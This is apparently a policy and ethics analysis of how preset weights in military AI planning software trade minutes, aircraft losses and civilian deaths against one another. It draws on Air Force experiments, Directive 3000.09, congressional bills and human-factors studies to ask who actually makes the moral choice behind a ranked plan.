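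Each stage in the table has an approver. A program manager accepts the delivery, a test official accepts the results, and a commander approves the plan. None of them necessarily approves the weight, and each can reasonably assume that somebody else checked it. Blanchard and Bruun use the phrase "many hands problem" for the difficulty of assigning responsibility when a system's behavior reflects decisions by many people. The simplest remedy would be to name an owner for each weight that affects lives and record a dated reason for its value. Later users would then know whom to ask about the value, though this wouldn't ensure that it was a good one.

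### Tuning in the Air Force's experiments

The Air Force's 2025 Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) experiments show how much can depend on work done shortly before a test. In each of the two described here, six industry teams and one military team built tools for battle managers in Las Vegas.

DASH 2, held that summer, concerned the choice of a weapon system to destroy an identified target, much like the Maven Smart System demonstration. *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (U.S. Department of War, 2025) reports that the software produced recommendations in less than ten seconds. Two vendors each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 solutions every three minutes. No crew could read that many, so any practical version needs a way to filter or rank them, and the filter will reflect somebody's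 view of what matters.

The tools had been in development for only two weeks and were about as accurate as people. In one case, a single adjustment to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. The department doesn't say what the adjustment was. It may have been a change to a weight, or a repair that involved no value judgment, such as fixing a rule that sent aircraft on trips longer than their fuel allowed. Either way, one technical change can affect a fifth or more of a tool's recommendations, and developers can identify it from test results without a commander hearing of it.

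Testing is meant to prompt such adjustments, and most are surely welcome. They become a problem when engineers tune a weight to satisfy evaluators. If the evaluators prefer fast plans, engineers will raise the weight on speed until the tool's plans satisfy them, and units whose commanders never met the evaluators will receive plans shaped by that preference. The designers of the Metric of Evil also fitted its weights to experts' verdicts, but that program came with an account of who the experts were.

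Records from such tests may also stay with the firms. In DASH 2, companies kept the intellectual property rights to their tools, while the Air Force learned what future software would need to do. That arrangement encourages firms to take part, but it doesn't by itself give the Air Force a vendor's reasons for its choices.

Operators from the United States, Canada and Britain took part in DASH 3 in September 2025, which required whole courses of action. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley) reports that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the plans people made. People typically took around 19 minutes, while the software generated plans in under a minute.

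The comparison favors the software in several ways. The 97% is the best tool's score, and the published accounts give no scores for the others. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the effort, told Breaking Defense that the scenario deliberately took the operators outside their normal training. Most knew air operations, but the problems also involved space, cyber and naval forces. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The operators worked under time pressure with unclassified substitutes for their usual networks and data. None of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, and generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps toward an executable plan in the Air Force's framework.

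People and software received the same briefing package of about 20 pages, which ranged from the commander's intent to spreadsheets of missile and jammer performance. The firm behind the 97% tool had prepared that package for its software. In Ohlund's words, it "had normalized all the data" and "had translated all the narratives". Converting a spreadsheet is mostly clerical work, but translating a commander's intent can require judgment. If the intent asks for quick action and low risk to aircrews, whoever turns it into inputs may have to decide which takes precedence. Nobody has published the translation, so it's impossible to tell whether this firm made such decisions or only changed the format.

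Henley lists risk, fuel, time constraints, the mix of forces and routes among the factors the tools considered. Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense says who set the weights on them, or whether the tools used weights at all, and the department doesn't say in its account of DASH 2. A validity score doesn't show whether the weights were good. A plan is valid if it could work, so a fast plan that loses two aircraft can be as valid as a slow one that loses none. A tool could score 97% with any of several exchange rates between time and aircraft, each of which would rank a different valid plan first.

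First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, one of the operators, described some outputs as "about 80% solutions" that gave people a good foundation to build on. Officers who rework the plans may correct a poor trade-off, but they are less likely to if they accept the first plan for lack of time.

### Human command and machine control

The tools in the DASH experiments helped people with parts of an existing process. Bryan Clark, Dan Patt and Harrison Schramm propose a larger change in *Mosaic Warfare* (2020), a report for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a think tank. They would supplement large, expensive ships and aircraft with many smaller units that commanders could combine in different ways. A staff couldn't work through the combinations quickly enough, so *Mosaic Warfare* divides the work into human command and machine control. The commander chooses the overall approach and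 assigns the tasks. A control program then finds the available units and proposes how to combine them.

Under this division, the commander provides objectives, priorities and limits, but not exchange rates between different kinds of loss. Suppose a commander orders the program to disable a radar by 6 a.m. without crossing a neighboring country's airspace, and three combinations would meet both requirements. One would probably lose four cheap drones, another would expose a pilot to a small risk, and the third would use a missile that might injure people in a nearby village. To propose one of them first, the program must weigh the drones, the pilot's risk and the villagers' injuries against one another, and the order doesn't specify how.

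When the program presents all three proposals, the commander can supply the rate by choosing among them. With hundreds of combinations, the program would have to discard most of them first, and the discarded ones might include the plan the commander would have wanted. The program could also prompt the commander for rates directly, in units an officer understands, such as how many drones the commander would give up to spare the pilot a 1% risk of death. Answering takes time, though, and mosaic warfare is supposed to help a force decide faster than its enemy. The more the concept depends on speed, the more tempting it is to use rates that someone entered earlier.

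### Whether the autonomous weapons directive applies

The best-known US rule on autonomy in war is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. Its 2023 text covers autonomous weapon systems, which can select and engage targets without further human intervention, and semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. Planning software that gives an officer a ranked list does not itself select or engage targets, so on its own it probably falls outside the directive.

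The boundary is less clear when software connects directly to a weapon. Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon may have functions such as cueing targets to operators and prioritizing selected targets. A ranking function in a weapon's fire-control computer may therefore come under the directive, even though the same function on a staff officer's laptop doesn't. Blanchard and Bruun point out that a system's category can depend on how people configure and use it, and give the example of the Patriot air defense system. In manual mode the operator decides whether to engage, and in "auto-fire" mode the system does. If a system used the same target values in both modes, switching modes would change its legal category but not the value judgment.

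Even where the directive applies, it doesn't regulate weights directly. It requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Commanders and operators must use the weapons it covers with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war (Garamone, 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*). But as of 2019 no weapon had been required to go through senior review, and officials can waive it for urgent military need, according to Breaking Defense.

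One provision in *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* comes close to covering weights. According to the text in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy, after senior officials approve an autonomous weapon, a later version needs a new review if its "system algorithms" differ substantially. Whether a new weight makes an algorithm substantially different is open to argument. An engineer could say that only a parameter has changed, not the code. In the earlier example, however, raising the weight on civilian deaths from 0.25 to 0.4 changed the top plan from A to B. A test based on how often the recommendations change would catch this, but a comparison of the code might not.

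The directive may already be changing. On June 5, 2026, President Trump's memorandum NSPM-11 gave the department 90 days to update it and called for annual reviews after that. The deadline fell in early September, and it is unclear whether the department has issued the new text. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favors a more modest update to the existing definitions. CSIS's broader definition would bring more planning software under review, but it would not by itself give reviewers a reason to open the configuration file.

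International discussion has the same gap. Blanchard and Bruun noted in June 2025 that states had no dedicated forum for decision support systems, although they had debated autonomous weapons for more than a decade and had a group of governmental experts on them since 2016. They describe three options: adding decision support to the talks on weapons, starting a separate process, or leaving it to wider discussions of military AI. The existing talks have the expertise, but they concern systems that act without a person, while the concern with planning software is how it influences the person who acts. Blanchard and Bruun therefore ask states to consider a dedicated process, while acknowledging the extra cost and the risk of contradictory rules.

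### Legal review, testing and the 2026 AI policy

Lawyers could examine a weight before a system enters service. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to review whether the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States hasn't ratified the protocol, but Pentagon policy requires legal reviews of weapons the department acquires or modifies.

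It is less clear whether those reviews must include planning software. Blanchard and Bruun report that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would include two kinds of decision support system: those built into weapon platforms, which it treats as "means" of warfare, and those that influence how forces use weapons, which it treats as "methods". The second category seems to cover a program that ranks strikes. States have not addressed the question systematically.

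The law permits a range of exchange rates rather than setting one, so a reviewing lawyer could reject only a rate outside that range. The lawyer could still ask who chose the rate, for which missions, and whether a unit could change it after the review. Unless the lawyer knows whether a unit could change the rate, approval of the delivered settings would give little assurance about the settings in use.

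Acquisition tests have a similar gap. Testers usually check whether a system meets its requirements, so software can't fail for using the wrong exchange rate if the requirements don't specify one. For example, the requirements might be that at least 95% of plans are feasible and that the program produces them within a minute. A program could meet both while valuing a civilian death at two minutes or at two hours. The department could close this gap fairly cheaply by asking vendors to state the exchange rates and testers to confirm them by checking predicted results one at a time.

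The 2026 policy on AI vendors concerns a different kind of control, over how models may be used. In January, the Pentagon decided that vendors must allow "any lawful use" of their models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Its dispute with Anthropic began when the company refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

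That dispute concerned restrictions written into a contract, where both sides could read them. A weight can restrict use less visibly. If a vendor set the weight on civilian harm very high, its program would rarely recommend some lawful strikes, though it would not forbid them. If the weight were very low, the program would recommend such strikes more often. The phrase "any lawful use" doesn't determine which default weight the vendor should deliver, because many weights are lawful. If the department wants its own officials to make such choices, it has to specify the weights or at least approve the vendor's.

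### What Congress has asked

Members of Congress have asked about planning software, but the public questions and bills described here don't mention its weights. On June 12, a week after NSPM-11, Senator Ruben Gallego sent Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth six questions about the coming update to Directive 3000.09. Gallego (2026) asked how the update would prevent friendly fire from causes including "targeting recommendations produced by AI-enabled decision support systems". He also asked which staff would address the risk such systems pose to civilians. An official could have answered both questions without revealing how any system trades friendly losses against civilian harm.

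Senators also introduced six bills on military AI in May and June, and both chambers put related provisions into their versions of the annual defense authorization act. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) surveys them, and no provision it describes requires anyone to disclose or approve a weight, a default or an exchange rate. Several could still reach one indirectly:

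- Section 1524 of the House version would extend Directive 3000.09 to AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force, and it would require auditability.
- Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require tests with a realistic civilian presence, which could show whether nearby civilians affect the recommended plan.
- Senator Mark Kelly's bill would require the military to keep records of targeting decisions.

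Other proposals would not address the problem. Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill would allow a waiver for some autonomous weapons if their error rate is no higher than that of trained operators. An error rate can reveal mistaken identifications but not a badly chosen weight. Schiff's bill would also hold a named commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements, but that commander could end up answering for a trade-off that a vendor had fixed years before.

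The two chambers have to negotiate a common text and often finish in December or January. On October 22, the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging lawmakers to include safeguards. In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) proposed questions for defense officials about AI in targeting and the protection of civilians.

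Just Security criticizes the bills for giving little guidance on what information the military must keep to reconstruct a decision. For a ranked list, the military would need to keep the candidate plans, their predicted results, the formula with its scales and hard limits, the weights in force at the time, and a record of who last changed them. An investigator could then rerun the ranking and calculate the switching points, the weights at which a different plan would rank first. With only the approved plan and the commander's signature, an investigator could not tell whether a slightly higher weight on civilian harm would have put another plan first.

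## Whether commanders can see and change the weights

An investigator with good records can reconstruct a ranking months later, but an officer has to judge it before approving a plan. How well the officer can do that depends on how much access the software gives to its weights. Access has four degrees: knowing that the weights exist, seeing their values, seeing how they affect the ranking, and changing them.

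Plans A and B from the earlier three-plan example show how an officer can have one degree of access to the weights without the next. Plan A is faster than Plan B but kills more civilians, and it ranks first when all four weights are equal.

| The officer can | Example | What the officer still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Know that weights exist | The manual mentions a balance of speed, success, losses and civilian harm | Any idea whether civilian harm counts for half the score or almost nothing |
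| See their values | A settings page lists four weights of 0.25 | The exchange rate of 12 minutes per death, and the fact that Plan B would win at a weight above one third |
| See their effect | The screen shows Plan B overtaking Plan A at 18 minutes per death | A way to apply another rate, because an administrator has locked the settings |
| Change them | The officer raises the weight on civilian deaths to 0.4, and Plan B moves to first place | Control over the criteria and scales, which the designer chose |

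An officer who sees four weights of 0.25 may well take them for a neutral setting. If the program also shows their effect, the officer knows that Plan A is better only if avoiding a death is worth less than 18 minutes, and can pick Plan B from the list even when the weights are locked. For a single strike, seeing the effect may therefore help more than being able to change the weights. Changing them matters more when the program discards most plans before anyone sees them, or when it replans too often for anyone to correct each plan by hand.

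Public accounts of Maven don't mention any weights that a user could see or change, so the evidence on whether commanders can do either comes from published designs and experiments. Most of the experiments were done with students.

### Screens that explain the score

A recent German design displays a score and its parts without the weights. *Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams* (Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich, 2026) describes a display for fighter pilots who manage several drones from the cockpit. If a newly discovered missile battery makes the current plan unworkable, the planning software proposes alternatives and the display shows them side by side. For each plan, one bar shows the mission's expected success rate. Two more bars show how well the plan meets the mission's objectives and how risky it is, and icons below them turn yellow or red to mark problems.

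Ernst and colleagues give the example of a plan with 60% compliance with objectives, 80% risk and a 40% success rate. They describe the success rate as the sum of the other two measures and mention no weights. The figures fit an equal-weight average, since 80% risk leaves 20% safety and the average of 60 and 20 is 40. This is an inference from one example, and the numbers may be placeholders. If this is right, ten points of extra risk cancel out ten points of extra compliance, and the success rate, which a pilot would naturally read as a forecast, is partly a value judgment.

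The risk icons cover the pilot's own aircraft, the drones, other friendly forces and mishaps. None represents civilian harm, although Ernst and colleagues say the human is crucial if a plan needs an ethical review. They want pilots to set priorities and enter preferences, but the published design includes no control for weights. They developed the design with several fighter pilots but have not yet evaluated it with them.

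More explanation on the screen doesn't necessarily make people more critical. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, a 2024 experiment, 131 students chose between two unmanned vehicles in each of 200 missions. The screen showed weights for travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect the vehicle. In an easy mission, one criterion might have a weight of 80% and the others 10% each, while in a hard one, two criteria might have 45% each. A software aid recommended a vehicle and was right 75% of the time. The students had up to 25 seconds to accept the recommendation or choose the other vehicle.

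In half the missions, the students also saw which vehicle the aid rated better on each criterion and how it had calculated the results. With this information, they accepted correct advice more often, decided faster and found the work easier. But they were no better at rejecting wrong advice, and their overall bias toward agreeing with the aid increased. *Transparent systems, opaque results* cites a meta-analysis which found that explaining how automation worked made people more accurate and more aware of the situation, but also more dependent on the automation.

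These results provide little evidence about whether people would notice a weight they disagreed with. The aid's errors in the 2024 experiment were factual, such as overlooking the effect of rain on a route. The experimenters set the weights and used them to define the right answer, so a student who thought fuel deserved more weight and chose accordingly would have been counted as wrong.

One alternative is to show officers the predicted results without ranking the options. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues tested something close to this in another simulated vehicle task. Additional information improved decisions only when it came with a recommendation, although they had expected it to help most without one. Participants seemed to examine the information more closely when they had no recommendation. Removing the ranking would avoid a hidden exchange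 rate between objectives, but officers might make slower and less accurate decisions, as participants without recommendations did.

### Changing priorities during a mission

The most direct experiment on changing weights dates from 2012. For *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, Clare, Cummings and colleagues recruited 30 students and researchers, only one of whom had military experience. Each participant supervised two unarmed aircraft, an armed aircraft and a boat, all simulated. The vehicles searched for ten hidden targets, tracked the ones they found and destroyed hostile ones when the rules of engagement allowed. Planning software divided the tasks among the vehicles, while the participant identified targets and approved every weapon launch.

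Clare and colleagues divided the participants into three groups of ten. One group used software with a fixed objective function. Another could select one of five priorities at a time: covering new ground, carrying out searches the participant had requested, tracking targets, destroying hostile targets, or saving fuel. The third group could select any combination of the five.

A selected priority had a weight of 1.0 and an unselected one had 0.05. The exception was destroying hostile targets, which had a weight of 0 unless selected, so that the software would not plan an attack without permission. Participants could therefore choose which priorities mattered more but not how much more, because the designers had already fixed a selected priority's weight at 20 times that of most unselected ones.

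Everyone completed two 20-minute missions, one with fixed rules of engagement and one with new rules every five minutes. Ten minutes into the second kind, for example, the rules put close tracking first, fuel second and destroying hostile targets third. Neither set of controls could express that order. People limited to a single choice had to leave out two of the priorities, and people who could choose any combination could only weight all three equally.

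| | Fixed function | One priority at a time | Any combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average changes per mission | Not possible | 28.3 | 12.4 |
| Replanning sessions with at least one change | Not possible | 66.8% | 35.5% |
| People who broke the rules of engagement | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Confidence and self-rated performance | Lower | Lower | Highest |

The three groups did not differ significantly in overall mission performance, which covered the area searched, targets found, time spent tracking and hostile targets destroyed. Even so, the group with free combination felt more confident and thought it had performed better.

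The results on awareness vary by measure. During the missions, participants answered questions about the situation by chat. The free-combination group answered more accurately than the single-choice group, but its lead over the fixed-function group fell just short of statistical significance. When intelligence arrived about unidentified targets, both groups with adjustable priorities relabeled them better than the fixed-function group. Adjusting priorities did not measurably increase workload. In the mission with changing rules, the free-combination group even replied to chat questions faster than the fixed-function group.

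Limiting people to one priority had a clear advantage only in the first five minutes of the changing mission, when the rules put searching first and that group found more targets than either of the others. The limit suited the mission poorly once several things mattered, and four of the ten people in the group complained about it in writing.

All three people who broke the rules were also in this group. They destroyed a hostile target during the first ten minutes of the changing mission, when the rules prohibited it. The software gave attacks no weight unless the user selected them, and only the user could approve a launch, so each violation probably took two wrong decisions. Clare and colleagues suspect that the constant switching made errors more likely, but couldn't rule out inexperience or poor training. The pattern is a warning sign, but it could be due to chance, since three rule-breakers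 randomly distributed among the 30 participants would all land in the same group about 9% of the time.

Having the permission to attack on the same panel as a preference for saving fuel may also have mattered. A participant switching rapidly between the five options could turn on attacks while making an ordinary adjustment. If the designers had made the ban a hard limit outside the panel, the software would not have planned the attacks, whatever the participant selected.

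Clare and colleagues don't know whether participants simply set better weights than the designers had, or whether their steering produced results the software could not have achieved alone. The five priorities closely matched the experimenters' performance measures, which participants knew. That should have favored the groups with adjustable priorities, yet they did no better overall. The experiment also tested how well people carry out priorities that someone else gives them. No civilians were at risk, and participants did not have to weigh lives against time.

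### What counts as the best plan

In an earlier experiment, people applied their own priorities. Forest and colleagues (2007), whose work Clare and colleagues summarize, had six participants plan missions for several unmanned aircraft, with targets of known value and risk. Some versions of the software let participants change the weights on five factors: target value, risk, the share of available missiles used, distance and mission time. The instructions encouraged them to maximize target value and minimize time.

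A version in which nobody could change the weights produced the best plans, judged by value and time alone, but participants rated the version with the most control highest. In interviews afterward, they confirmed that they had used their own tolerance for risk and considered more than the two stated goals. Thomer (2007), a thesis that Clare and colleagues cite for the same experiment, reports that designing the software to help users judge how far to trust it affected their trust and, in some cases, the quality of the final plans.

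Whether the participants did worse depends on what the instructions were meant to cover. Suppose one plan destroys targets worth 100 points in 60 minutes, with a 20% chance of losing an aircraft. Another destroys targets worth 95 points in 65 minutes, with a 5% chance of losing one. The first plan is better on both stated goals, so an experimenter would mark down anyone who chose the second, even though many air commanders would choose it.

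An operator who raises the weight on risk may be overriding a commander who considered the risk and accepted it, or correcting an omission by one who forgot to mention it. The final score looks the same in both cases, and six people are far too few to show how often either would happen. The experiment does show that when users can change the weights, a program can score worse on its official goals even though the users consider its plans better.

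Commanders who change a weight are setting the priorities of their own operation, but operators who change one may be overriding the commander without either of them noticing. A planning system could therefore let both see the effect of the weights but allow only the commander, or staff acting on the commander's instructions, to change them.

### Software that adopts a person's priorities

Developers can also match software to a person's priorities without asking that person for weights. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, has tried this in a program on battlefield triage, which means sorting casualties for treatment. Turek (2024), in *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*, describes the aim as algorithms that share the decision-making attributes of trusted people, such as their tolerance for risk. The program defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate a difficult decision to the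 software.

McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, report results for four attributes:

- how far a person gives priority to patients according to their moral responsibility for the situation
- how far a person favors patients with closer ties to the person's own unit
- how much weight a person gives to their own safety
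- whether a person prefers to search for more casualties or stay with current patients

The researchers first measured these attributes in each participant. They then showed participants decisions by software with priorities similar to their own, by an unadjusted baseline version, and by software with very different priorities. Participants rated how much they trusted each one. The results cover 64 military medical personnel, mostly combat medics, out of 75 people recruited.

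Participants tended to trust software more when its decisions were closer to their own, but the correlation was modest, at 0.22 when the software matched one attribute and 0.23 when it matched several. Taken at face value, these correlations explain about 5% of the variation in trust. When participants who were willing to delegate had to choose between the matched software and the baseline, they chose the matched version 85% of the time. These findings are compatible because people can consistently prefer one of two programs without trusting it much, and the 85% excludes choices by anyone who preferred not to delegate.

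Trust is a poor test of whether a priority is right, as preference for one's own unit shows. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to decide the order in which wounded soldiers are treated. Software that closely matched a medic's loyalty to comrades could put a lightly wounded friend ahead of a badly wounded prisoner, and the medic might trust it more for doing so. McVay and colleagues measured this preference without recommending that anyone act on it, and the program concerns hard cases with several acceptable answers. The convention leaves room for a choice between two patients with equally urgent wounds. A designer would still need to restrict the preference to such ties, and a high trust rating wouldn't show whether the designer had done so.

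*ALIGN* (2025), which presents software for adjusting how language models make decisions, has a similar example. In a triage scenario, the unadjusted model treats a thief first because the thief has the more serious injuries. Another version is set to give great importance to "moral desert", or what each patient deserves. A user who thinks thieves should wait would probably prefer that version because it matches their opinion of thieves, but that match would not be evidence of sound triage.

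In *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024) tested more directly whether shared priorities improve results. They had 24 students search 40 simulated sites within 25 minutes. At each site, a software adviser recommended whether to send in an armored robot first. Sending the robot took about 15 seconds but protected a soldier from harm if there was a threat inside. The adviser scored its options by a weighted sum of lost health and lost time. One version kept its own weights. Another estimated each student's weights but used them only to predict the student's behavior. A third adopted the estimated weights as its own.

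| | Fixed weights | Estimates the user's weights | Adopts the user's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Recommendations followed, out of 40 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Performance score | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

The third version differed from the others by a statistically significant amount in trust and agreement, but not in performance. Bhat and colleagues calculated performance with the priorities each student had stated before the mission, so even by their own standards the students did not clearly do better with an adviser that shared their values, although they thought they had. Bhat and colleagues suggest that the students had enough information to decide for themselves, so the adviser mostly recommended what they would have done anyway. With only 24 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest improvement. Bhat and colleagues also caution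 that a person's own values may not be the best ones for the task.

In their computer simulations, an extremely cautious user ended up with low trust in an equally cautious adviser, even though the adviser's weights matched the user's own. The adviser kept recommending protection because of what might happen, while the user judged the advice by what did happen, and the precaution usually turned out to be unnecessary.

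Nobody told the students which version they were using, so some of them were changing the adviser's weights without knowing it. A user can have the last degree of access without the others. Suppose a planning program learned in the same way from a staff officer during a month of urgent missions. It might learn to accept more civilian harm for each minute saved, then apply that rate in a later month when there was no reason to hurry. To prevent this, designers would have to show officers what the program has learned and let them reset it.

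### Whether users leave the settings alone

Letting commanders see and change the weights makes little difference if they never do so. People often keep defaults, as employers have found when they enroll workers in pension plans automatically. A busy staff might also leave default weights unchanged, but the comparison may not hold, because an officer planning a strike has more reason to examine the settings than a new employee filling in forms.

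In a planning task studied by Clare and colleagues, people who could combine priorities freely left them unchanged in about 64% of replanning sessions, compared with 33% for people who could choose only one. This is only some evidence of inertia, because after the first change participants were keeping their own settings, which made sense when the rules had not changed. The single-choice group probably made more changes because it could not hold two priorities at once. Participants also knew the controls existed, since they had just completed a tutorial, a practice session and a test. A staff officer who received the software months ago, with weights already in place, might never have opened the settings page.

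Officers may also leave a weight alone because they don't understand what the number means. *Preference-Guided Multi-Objective UI Adaptation* (2025), a paper on software interface design, describes several tools in which people adjust weights by trial and error, and notes that people often find it hard to interpret the predicted values of different objectives. An officer would find an exchange rate in minutes per death easier to judge than a bare weight.

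Even users who change a default may not move far from it. Clare and colleagues used on/off switches because the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that people who start from a given number tend to adjust it too little. In the three-plan example, an officer who considers the default of 0.25 too low might raise the weight on civilian deaths to 0.3. Plan A would still rank first, because the ranking changes only when the weight reaches one third. Having acted on a moral concern, the officer might conclude that the software had taken civilians into account, even though the recommendation was the same as before.

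On/off switches avoid this, but they return the choice of numbers to the designer. The designer could instead deliver the program without a default and require the unit to enter an exchange rate before first using it. That would at least force somebody to choose, although a unit in a hurry might copy a neighboring unit's figure.

### The costs of adjustment

The time needed to adjust the weights varies greatly with the software. In the experiment by Forest and colleagues, each search for a plan took 20 to 30 seconds, and planning a mission could take up to 15 minutes. Trying ten settings would therefore take about four minutes, not counting the time to study the resulting plans. Clare and colleagues tested software that replanned during the mission and found no significant difference in replanning time among their three groups. Changing priorities can thus be quick if the controls are simple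 and the software is fast.

Newer tools let people describe what they want in ordinary language, which could also save time. Ceyhan's ParetoChat, for example, lets a user explore trade-offs by chatting with a language model. To simulate a user, Ceyhan gave another language model a fixed preference and a tool that scored any solution against that preference. The simulated user first explored widely and then concentrated on the most promising solutions. A real officer can't look up such a score and may not have a settled preference, so success with a simulated user wouldn't show how long an officer would need or how good the final choice would be.

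More frequent changes also create more chances for error, as the three violations in the single-choice group suggest. In a military staff, the most likely mistakes are ordinary ones, such as the night shift not knowing what the day shift changed. A program could reduce this risk by showing on its main screen any settings that differ from the standard ones.

When units can adjust the weights separately, they will sometimes treat similar people differently. Suppose one battalion values avoiding a civilian death at 10 minutes and its neighbor at 30. The first battalion's program would choose Plan A and the second's Plan B, a difference of 2.5 expected deaths. The danger villagers faced would then depend on which side of a unit boundary they lived on. That might be justified if the first battalion were about to lose a bridge and the second were conducting a routine raid, but it would be harder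 to defend if it reflected only the two commanders' temperaments.

A single rate for every unit would remove that inconsistency, but it would also ignore the difference between the bridge and the raid. A higher headquarters could instead permit a range, such as 20 to 40 minutes per death, and require approval to go outside it. Both battalions would then choose Plan B unless the first got an exception. The headquarters would have to justify the range, but it could do so before the operation, with legal advice and more time than either battalion would have.

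The most troubling problem with adjustable weights is that people can change them until a plan they already favor wins. Suppose the standard weight on civilian deaths is 0.4, which puts Plan B first, but an officer wants Plan A because it is faster. The officer can put Plan A first by lowering that weight to 0.3 and dividing the difference among the other three criteria. Anyone who later reads the printed ranking may think the officer followed the software's advice.

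Some users select priorities they don't hold, only to get a sensible plan. In the experiment by Clare and colleagues, one person who could combine criteria freely complained that the planner made poor decisions and "had to trick it into doing things". When users do this, the recorded weights no longer show what they valued. The real problem may be a missing criterion or a bad prediction, and engineers will have trouble finding it because the records will look as if the user simply changed priorities.

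Comparing real options can change an officer's priorities, so revising a weight after seeing the plans is not always manipulation. One check is whether the officer would accept the new rate in other cases. An officer who values avoiding a death at less than 18 minutes should be willing to apply the same rate tomorrow, even if it favors a plan the officer dislikes. If the officer wants Plan A for a reason specific to this target, changing the weight is the wrong way to get it.

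The officer can instead leave the weights alone, choose Plan A even though it ranks second, and record the reason. If the officer changes the weights, the program can keep the original ranking next to the new one. Either way, a reviewer can see that Plan B ranked first under the standard weights and ask why the officer chose a plan with 2.5 more expected deaths.

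## What becomes of the commander's moral choice

A commander who rejects the top-ranked plan and records why has clearly made a choice. If she accepts it, what she has chosen is less clear, because whoever set the weights had already made part of the decision.

Suppose a commander approves Plan A from the earlier three-plan example, which takes 10 minutes and kills an average of three civilians. The software shows her only that plan and its predicted results. It leaves out Plan B, which takes 25 minutes and kills an average of 0.5 civilians, because Plan B scored lower. All four weights are 0.25, so the program gives up at most 12 minutes to avoid one expected death. Now imagine three different histories for those weights:

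- She set them. Before the operation, she told her staff that 12 minutes was the most she would give up to avoid one expected civilian death. She gave them similar rates for aircraft and the chance of success, and they entered weights to match.
- She kept the default. When the software arrived, an officer told her that it came with a rate of 12 minutes per death and that she could change it. She left it alone.
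- She did not know. An engineer left the weights at 0.25, nobody mentioned them, and she believes that the software simply finds the best plan.

The plan, the expected deaths and the signature are the same each time.

### The plan and the rate behind it

In each history, the commander chose to attack with Plan A. She had read the prediction, so she also chose to accept three expected deaths. The histories differ in whether she chose the exchange rate that put Plan A on her screen instead of Plan B.

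Three tests help settle what becomes of the commander's moral choice. The first is knowledge, or whether she knew that the software was trading off deaths against minutes, and at what rate. The second is control, or whether she could have changed that rate. The third is authority, or whether someone entitled to decide for the force had decided on it.

| | Knowledge | Control | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
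| She set the weights | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the law and her orders allow the rate |
| She kept the default | Yes | Yes | Yes, on the same condition, once she adopts it |
| She did not know | No | No | No |

A commander who set the software's weights chose both the plan and the rate at which it trades minutes against deaths. She may have lacked the authority to choose that rate, for example if she set it at 12 minutes per death when her headquarters permits only 20 to 40.

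Keeping a default can also be a choice, just as people can agree to a contract that somebody else wrote. Whether it was a choice here depends largely on what the officer told her and when. If she heard only that all the weights were 0.25, she didn't know what she was accepting. If she heard the rate during an attack and had no time to think about it, she tolerated it more than she chose it.

When the commander did not know about the weights, the engineer controlled the rate at which the software traded minutes against villagers' lives, but had no authority to decide it. Nobody had converted the four weights into minutes per death, so the engineer may not have known the rate either, in which case nobody chose it.

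In *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025) propose that software, rather than a person, set the weights on ethical criteria. The software would simulate far more situations than people could judge one by one and calculate the weights from how much the results vary. People would design the measures beforehand and choose among a few finalists afterward. Akay and colleagues assume that a decision-maker who approves a measure and its range has already expressed how much it matters. But a commander could approve every measure without knowing how many minutes the formula would later count as equal to one death.

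The formula can also conflict with the reasons its designers give. Akay and colleagues write that a criterion shouldn't get a high weight if its results vary by a similar amount under every plan. Yet one of their methods bases the weight on entropy, which is highest when a quantity is spread evenly, so it gives those criteria more weight. Suppose two plans have variances of 0.04 and 0.04 on one criterion, and 0.07 and 0.01 on a second. The first criterion gets about 65% of the weight, though a commander who read only the stated reasons would expect it to get less than the second.

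### The displacement argument

The case of the commander who did not know suggests a general argument that preset weights can move a moral choice away from the person who approves the plan:

1. A person chooses a trade-off only if she knows of it and could have altered it.
2. A commander does not know of a hidden preset weight and could not have altered it.
3. So a commander who approves a plan ranked with such a weight has not chosen the trade-off in it.

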